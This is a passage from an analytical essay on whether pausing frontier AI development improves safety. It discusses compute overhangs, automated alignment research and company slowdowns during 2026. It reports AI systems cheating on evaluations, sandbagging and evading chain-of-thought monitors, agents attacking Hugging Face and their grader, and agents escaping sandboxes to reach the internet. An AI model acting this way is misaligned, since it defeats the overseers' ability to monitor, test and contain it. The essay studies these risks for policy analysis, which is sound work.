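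He also thinks starting this way leaves more flexibility. If software turned out to be the more dangerous route, governments could add computing power later. But if they began by building enormous numbers of chips and then found they could not control them, they would have to destroy extremely valuable property, which they would probably refuse to do.

The approach has two main drawbacks. Better methods are easier to steal or hide than data centres, so secret projects would benefit from them. More computing power may also be a safer source of capability than new methods, because it lets developers use large models that reason in readable text, while software progress may favour smaller models whose internal reasoning people can't read. Davidson is unsure which route is safer overall. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario is more optimistic about restricting the supply of chips,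 and thinks this alone could provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many cases.

To deter countries from using the overhang in Plan A, the AI Futures Project would have each country keep its data centres where the other could destroy them, so that either could punish a breach. Davidson doubts that this would work. A country would have to detect the breach within days and destroy the chips before the other side could copy its work elsewhere, and a government that hesitated for a few days might act too late. It would also have to accept losing its own data centres. To prevent the other side from rebuilding quickly, it would have to destroy chip factories and much of the robotic industry that had grown up around them.

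A pause can also end gradually. In the three-year example, lifting the cap all at once would allow a 27-fold jump on top of the normal tenfold growth, for a 270-fold increase in the first year. If the permitted amount instead rose 30-fold a year, developers would take three years to use up the overhang. If it rose only tenfold a year, they would never use it up, and the full three-year delay would remain. But a sudden collapse of the rules would still be dangerous, because it would release the 27-fold overhang all at once.

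Stein-Perlman recommends deciding in advance what will follow a cap, and prefers either a limit that rises gradually or a system in which companies must pass safety tests before each larger run. Rodriguez and Cox describe a different kind of gradual limit in Plan A, where countries trade permits for computing power, and this keeps economic growth to at most one doubling a year.

Limits on chips and training runs don't address methods that researchers discover but are forbidden to use. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, and an international body would decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Davidson points out that anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods almost immediately. A commenter on the scenario instead wants governments to restrict publication and allow only researchers with security clearance to work on advanced methods. Under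 this proposal, the United States and China would have inspectors in each other's laboratories.

Secrecy would slow research and make it harder for small groups to build dangerous systems. But one of the scenario's authors replied that it would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks and check companies' safety claims. Another commenter noted that if inspectors from both countries learned of an extremely efficient method, each government could run it in secret. To avoid an algorithmic overhang altogether, governments would have to slow the research itself, for example by limiting the computing power for experiments, but some of that research may also be useful for safety.

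## Is extra time in fact turned into safer AI?

So far, the speed of safety work has been an assumption. In the example with a yearly hazard of 10% and an exit rate of 5%, a one-year pause adds 3.3 percentage points to the chance of a safe end if safety work continues, but adds nothing if that work stops. The value of a real pause therefore depends on how much safer a year of work makes AI.

Nobody has measured whether extra time makes AI safer. To do so directly, researchers would have to know the chance that a particular system causes a catastrophe, both before and after a year of safety work. They can't observe either figure, and the only estimates of the risk are guesses. They have to rely on the history of the field, experiments with problems that are easy to score, and what AI companies report about their own models.

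### Does safety research need stronger models?

*AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, argues that a pause would hamper safety research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they test it and fix the faults they find. Belrose thinks a pause would disrupt this process. During a pause, researchers could have tested their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

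Belrose's evidence is the period before 2020, which she treats as an earlier "pause". Until OpenAI released GPT-3, safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued on internet forums and ran small experiments. Belrose writes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then at the forefront of the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. She expects a new pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become accepted because nobody can test them.

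Critics replied that the failure of the old methods doesn't show that the new ones work. If alignment is very hard, early attempts would probably fail whatever the method, and today's may be failing too. Belrose thought developers had made real progress by training chatbots to be helpful and harmless. Her critics suspected that such training teaches a model to play a nicer character without changing the goals it would pursue if it had more power.

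The years before 2020 are also a weak comparison to a pause because researchers had no general system then, while during a pause they would still have every existing one. The history suggests that they need something realistic to study, but not that they need a stronger model every year.

Belrose's other point, which is harder to answer, is that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, since the methods that made chatbots safer also made them more useful. A ban on capability research might therefore stop some safety research too, and she expects governments to make researchers seek approval for the rest. If these restrictions halved the pace of safety work, the pause in the example would gain 1.6 points instead of 3.3.

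### What is left to learn from existing models?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees with Belrose about 2023 but not about today. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used that time to advance alignment, but he doesn't estimate the size of the reduction.

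If stronger models make safety research more productive, a company might do better to wait even longer before slowing down. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft notes on how a leading AI company should use its lead, gives two reasons: AI systems will be able to do more of the safety work later, and researchers will have more powerful systems to study. If AI tripled the speed of safety research, four months of delay at that stage would allow as much safety research as a year of delay now. Bostrom's recommendation to pause once the system is finished rests on a similar assumption.

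Under the roadmap, the company would normally stop once its systems can take over AI research, including safety research. Beyond that point, stronger systems might not speed up the work, because people would still have to understand and check it. Continuing to that point is also risky. A company with a large lead can stop earlier and still have time left near the end. An early slowdown may also reduce its lead very little if the main rival advances mostly by stealing the leader's models and methods, since the rival then slows down too.

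An early delay also gives the field time to grow. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that money, researchers and knowledge can compound over longer periods. It puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied many AI safety researchers, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, the community would be 1.2 to 1.6 times as large after two years and 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten. This growth would matter less if AI systems did most of the research by then.

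Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful about what researchers can learn from weaker systems. Belrose quotes Yudkowsky's view that people have to get things right on the "first sufficiently-critical try". Soares compares advanced AI to a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Both want a halt, but not because they expect a solution within a year or two. Yudkowsky's remark that ordinary science could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries suggests a very low yearly chance of ending the risk for good.

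If the chance of finding a permanent solution is 1% a year and the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year, a one-year pause raises the chance of a safe end by 0.9 percentage points, from 9% to 10%, and a two-year pause raises it by 1.8 points. If the solution instead takes exactly a hundred years of sequential work, the gain almost disappears, with a two-year pause raising the chance of surviving until it arrives from 0.0045% to 0.0055%. On this view, a pause is useful mainly if it lasts for decades or gives governments time to agree on a permanent halt.

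### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on the speed of safety work. The three researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, asked AI agents to reduce ten known problems, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

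For each problem, the work went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five automated researchers, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, used the survey to propose training methods.
3. A monitor checked the code for each method. It rejected any method that used the test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The method trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.
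5. The automated researchers shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The scores came from three to five public tests for each problem. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, so that no method could succeed by making the model useless.

In all ten cases, the leading method improved the model's score on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the methods did not eliminate the problems. In two runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

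For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without failing the check on general abilities.

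The contest favored the automated researchers. The humans had one attempt each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The automated researchers learned from every attempt, and their best score was the highest of about 150, so it probably included some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have done better.

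The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours therefore cost up to $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working for eight hours. The automated researchers also did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that started from a human idea.

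Much of this supports Amodei's claim about existing models. Even small ones, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, had faults that a few days of automated work could reduce. For such problems, though, enough computing power and good tests seem to matter more than a pause of several years. The value of the extra years depends more on problems that researchers can't test in half an hour.

### Can each model align the next?

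Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what companies may do in future, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version's score to 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, scored 72%.

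If every generation could do this for the next, safety might keep pace with capability. But the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit score that Chen and colleagues reported. The researchers didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The two models also scored close together on a general capability index, at 156 and 158, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method would work across a large gap in capability.

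Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a system works on a task for days, so each experiment would take much longer than the 30-minute training runs in their study. Capability researchers usually get clearer results sooner. If that difference persists, slowing capability research while safety experiments continue would help alignment catch up.

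Automated research also needs a known problem and a way to score progress on it. New or rare failures have no tests yet, and some may have seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict such failures from earlier generations of models, but they have not shown that this works.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

There may be no reliable way to score work on the hardest alignment problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways alignment research could go wrong if AI systems did it. The systems might deliberately sabotage it. They might fail to find a solution, though people would at least know they had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain serious mistakes that neither people nor AI systems noticed, and developers would then launch a misaligned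 system they believed was safe.

The last possibility changes what a faster exit rate is worth. In the earlier example, doubling the exit rate raises the chance of a safe end from 33% to 50%. But if one in three of the faster solutions is wrong and leads to catastrophe, the chance falls back to 33%, and the extra speed gains nothing. If people working without AI would have made the same mistakes just as often, automation still raises the chance from 22% to 33%.

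Chen and colleagues found deliberate cheating in only 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) in their automated experiment. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents designed training data to imitate a test or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as their best came from a cheating attempt. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system that pursued high scores more strongly could manipulate the tests.

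### Better behaviour, but harder to check

Safety researchers can also lose tools they already have. Many current AI systems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Companies monitor this text for signs that a system is planning something harmful. This works only while the text reveals the reasoning that matters.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that this monitoring was less effective than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could perform badly on purpose without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI's fuller technical account, quoted in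 The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid the monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thought this might limit evasion to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra was better aligned overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

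Fewer flags are less reassuring if monitors have become worse at catching bad behaviour. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times. If the monitors catch 80 cases from the first and only 40 from the second, the second appears twice as safe. Nothing OpenAI published suggests such a large drop in detection during ordinary use, and its monitors check a model's actions as well as its reasoning. Still, because Astra's reasoning is harder to follow, it is harder to judge how much its behaviour has really improved.

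Future designs could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and can allow more reasoning without written text. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until people could no longer follow the reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily blame it for Astra's own reduced readability. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

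If that happened, some safety work would lose its value as AI advanced. A pause that began while AI's reasoning was still readable would preserve this way of checking it for longer. This is a reason to slow down earlier than the roadmap advises, before safety research is at its most productive.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes an overall judgement of the risk that misalignment in its models leads to catastrophic harm. During 2026, the judgement became less reassuring.

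| Date | Model | Anthropic's judgement of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| August | Models covered by Anthropic's risk report | Low |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

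The February wording comes from Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, which covers the narrower danger of harmful actions by the model itself. The Sonnet 5 wording comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies a new model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the judgement for Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5*.

The change to "low" came before Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged the risk low in its *Risk Report* (2026) in August and kept that judgement in the Opus 5.5 system card. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which tests models in thousands of simulated situations.

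Good test scores don't establish how dangerous a model is. In the August report, Anthropic listed several ways its assessment could be wrong. For example, models might be better at acting secretly than it believed, or might recognise more often that they were being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get good scores and still be dangerous.

The labels also have no numbers attached, so nobody can say whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or ten times. Anthropic is assessing its own products, but a less reassuring rating is unlikely to help its business, so the change is somewhat more credible than an improvement would have been.

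In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz had already offered a general explanation for the trend. He thinks the risk is rising because alignment methods are improving more slowly than capabilities. He also warns that the absence of a disaster is only modest evidence that the risk is low.

If he is right, risk can rise even when safety work is effective. Suppose a year of safety work lowers the risk from a system of fixed capability by 20%, while a year of normal capability progress raises it by 30%. Together they raise a 20% risk to 20.8%. If capability stood still while safety work continued, the risk would instead fall to 16%. The ratings and the findings about Astra show what happened while capability advanced at full speed, so we can't tell from them how much a pause would achieve.

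### How much risk does a year remove?

Explicit estimates of what extra time is worth are personal judgements, and they vary widely. Replying to comments on her essay, Belrose put the chance that a technical failure of alignment would cause an existential catastrophe at 1–2%, so even a pause that solved alignment completely would reduce the risk by at most two percentage points. She put the chance that an enforced global pause would lead to tyranny at 30–40%, so on her estimates no amount of safety research could justify such a pause.

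A safety researcher arguing for large-scale practical work on alignment guessed that it could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%, given a huge effort, very good execution and powerful AI systems to experiment on. The researcher gave no timetable. If the work took ten years and removed the same share of the remaining risk each year, that share would be about 21%. The risk would fall by 10.3 percentage points in the first year and 1.3 in the tenth.

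Another commenter in the same debate considered a moral view on which a delay is worthwhile only if each year lowers extinction risk by more than one percentage point, and still thought that a delay of about ten years before wildly superhuman AI would probably make sense. That implies a total reduction of at least ten points. The two judgements are compatible, since the tenth year in the calculation above still lowers the risk by more than one point.

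| Source of the judgement | Fall in risk | Implied gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey-based simulation of the race to solve alignment | Not stated as a total | 0.1 points |
| Belrose | At most 1–2 points in total | At most 1–2 points, even if one year were enough |
| Ten-year delay worthwhile at one point a year | At least 10 points | At least 1 point |
| 50% to 5%, if it took ten years | 45 points | 4.5 points on average |
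| 50% to 5%, if it took three years | 45 points | 15 points on average |
| Gan's 12-month pause with learning at the usual rate | 75% to 40% | 35 points |

None of these figures is a measurement, not even those from the simulation and Gan's model, and they do not all describe the same danger. Amodei's claim would fit in the middle of the table if "greatly" means that two years would halve the risk from his earlier guess of 10–25%. That would be a gain of between 2.5 and 6.3 percentage points a year.

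Much of the disagreement about the value of an extra year comes from different estimates of the starting risk. If a year of work removes a fifth of the existing risk, it removes 0.3 percentage points from a risk of 1.5%, 4 points from a risk of 20% and 15 points from a risk of 75%. People who agree on how productive safety research is could therefore still differ fiftyfold on the value of a year.

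A critic also argued that the work could not cut the risk by 90%, from 50% to 5%, because the proposed methods would tend to succeed or fail together and people would carry them out imperfectly. If the programme removed 90% of half the risk but could do nothing about the other half, the total would fall from 50% to 27.5%, an average of about 2.3 points a year over ten years. More years of the same work could then remove at most another 2.5 points, and further progress would need a different approach to alignment.

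## What have the slowdowns of 2026 bought?

In 2026 some of the leading AI companies slowed down, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. Nobody has measured whether this made a catastrophe less likely, but we can look at what each company stopped, what it did with the time, and what its rivals did.

### The employee letter and the August pauses

The slowdowns followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to do this, and they sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system grading them.

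In the same month, employees of AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). akrolsmir's copy lists 1,134 signatories as of 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some signatories were in a position to set the pace of AI development themselves.

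In August, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. For two weeks it also stopped all the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and moved about 150 engineers to alignment and security.

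OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the pause on the large run ended. OpenAI had built the model by early August, so the mixed safety results described in the previous section are weak evidence of what the pause achieved.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

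He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
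3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because companies have little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. The second step is harder. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his suggestion that companies set voluntary standards while they wait for laws. He would also keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that China couldn't use a slowdown to overtake the United States.

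The pauses so far have been much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

### OpenAI's 11 days

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

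During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These let the agents escape, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with other agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

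One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore probably made some organisations outside OpenAI safer too.

The work done during the 2026 slowdowns was mostly on containment, which makes it harder for a misaligned system to do damage but doesn't make the system less misaligned. In terms of the earlier models, this work lowers the hazard rate but does little to bring a permanent end to the hazard closer.

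The evidence that the repairs worked comes largely from OpenAI. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year and found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

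OpenAI's competitors did not pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. OpenAI launched its own new model, GPT-6 Sol, minutes later. Its pause didn't cover releasing models it had already trained.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

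OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October the earlier model would have come out. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It was also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, and OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters.

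Holding back a release protects the public from misuse and from accidents on customers' computers. It does much less to reduce the danger inside the company, where researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. Delaying a release is therefore a poor substitute for delaying training or internal use if the concern is recursive self-improvement.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced the longest of the delays on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

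In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes how Anthropic is using the time. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from its technical teams. It had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. It was also improving its training data and, before adopting new methods, checking whether they would make models harder to monitor.

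The figure of 18,000 is a better measure of effort than of safety, because we can't tell from it how serious the problems were or how many remain. But moving senior people from capability research to safety work is a sacrifice for Anthropic, and it matters more than the calendar delay because it could slow capability and speed up safety at the same time.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it was in a strong position when it paused.

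In its stock market prospectus in late October, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month and described it as a way to protect its models against theft. Some critics suspected that the company had missed its schedule and was presenting this as restraint. The disclosure makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the safety reason afterwards, though it could still have had other reasons for the delay.

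Its rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, notes that Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had published a model that came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out what he wants the law to require and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risk very small, though never zero, through how they build and test their systems. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

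He proposed five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. A speed limit would apply to AI that improves AI. A company could not pass certain capability levels unless its safety and security had improved to match.

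Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work.

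A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the older model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before.

1. During a 14-day wait, researchers do 14 days of work at the old speed.
2. With the new model, the same work would have taken 9.3 days.
3. The wait therefore delays progress by 4.7 days.

A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay progress by 20 to 30 days per model. Over six generations of models, that would add up to between four and six months, compared with about four weeks for the 14-day rule. If each model instead tripled the speed of research, these delays would double. So the rule would slow progress most when AI was speeding up research the most, which is when Amodei wants it to work.

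Its other benefit, which doesn't depend on delay, is that people would have time to study a model before it helped build its successor. They might find a fault that the model would otherwise have passed on.

### How much is a few weeks worth?

The slowdowns compare as follows if METR's time horizon (the length of task an AI can complete half the time) doubles every four months.

| Slowdown | What stopped | Length | Share of a doubling | Growth in task length over that time |
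|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | One-ninth | 8% |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | One-eleventh | 6% |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | One-third | 27% |
| The extra year Amodei hopes for | Not specified | 1 year | Three doublings | Eightfold |

These figures are upper limits, because every company continued some work on capabilities and may make up part of the lost time after restarting the rest.

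The delays are also small compared with how much AI has sped up research. Freedom Bunker reports that in November, METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of this acceleration came from AI doing AI research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. If a company working at twice its old speed stopped completely for six weeks, it would still average 1.77 times its old speed over the year. It would have to stop for six months to bring that average down to its old speed.

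Six weeks looks longer when compared with the gaps between competitors. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that lead over China. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, although share prices move for many reasons.

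In the earlier example, with a yearly hazard of 10% and an exit rate of 5%, a six-week pause by every company would add about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe for good, provided safety work continued. An 11-day pause would add about 0.1 points. If only one of three equally dangerous companies paused, the gains would be a third as large.

Lasting repairs could easily matter more than the time itself. If the work done in those 11 days permanently lowered the total hazard by 1%, from 10% to 9.9% a year, it would add about 0.2 points. A short pause can therefore be useful, but mainly if it gets a company to fix something it would otherwise have left broken.

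### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI has since argued that companies should not have to pause alone. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that no developer would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that these could outpace progress on monitoring.

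He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and usually a more capable model. Different companies could measure perplexity in the same way, but a model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify what progress on monitoring would be enough, or who would verify it.

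Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported shared limits on 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. If an 11-day pause was enough of a disadvantage to mention, companies are unlikely to stop for a year without an agreement that also binds their rivals.

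### Support and opposition

Several industry leaders quickly supported Amodei's first essay. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to give outside evaluators the same access, a commitment that others can check. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy. Parekh also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

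Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that companies should police themselves without a cartel or anyone's permission. President Trump dismissed the idea, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". His adviser David Sacks argued that if Amodei really thinks AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. But later in September, Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says calls for steps similar to embedded evaluators.

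Other critics distrusted the regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also thought that rules only large companies could afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this by covering only companies at or near the frontier, but a smaller company that caught up would still have to pay to comply.

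Amodei's proposed law would also apply only to American companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that this is no reason to reject it, because the United States can slow China in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz also agrees that states should be free to pass stricter rules and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause.

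But Mowshowitz thinks Amodei assumes the most important point, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts they will do the same for superintelligence, and calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also objects to the company's strategy of staying near the front so that others copy its safety practices, because this encourages them to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly.

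Olle Häggström objects that the delays are far too short. After the first essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when he needed to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revised the 50 to 85. Häggström calculated that if Anthropic lost control of its models after six more generations, six waits of 14 days would postpone the disaster by 84 days. He called this optimistic because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. If research continues with the older model, as in the example above, the delay is about four weeks.

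He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60 to 90 days unless its competitors do too. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei would presumably reply that a company that stops alone loses its influence and leaves the lead to less careful rivals. Häggström would rather Anthropic stopped alone and used the decision to warn the public. Scott Alexander has argued against that strategy, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

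### What would show that a pause had worked?

The simplest evidence would come from running the same test on the same model before and after the safety work. Late in July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. If the institute repeated the test after a pause and found such actions in only five runs, the fall could easily be due to chance. It would need about 540 runs before the pause and as many after to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved.

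OpenAI could test its containment in a similar way, by giving the same agents the same computing power and time to try to escape from the old environment and from the repaired one, and letting METR or Redwood check the results. Counting repairs is not enough, because a company that searches harder will find and fix more flaws even if its systems were safer to begin with.

To show that the pause made the difference, researchers would also need to know what would have happened without it. They could compare how quickly a company fixed serious problems during the pause and in ordinary months, and count the people and chips it moved to safety work. Pachocki has published years of OpenAI's internal data on perplexity. If other companies did the same, outsiders could see whether the pauses had slowed their progress or whether they had caught up a few months later.

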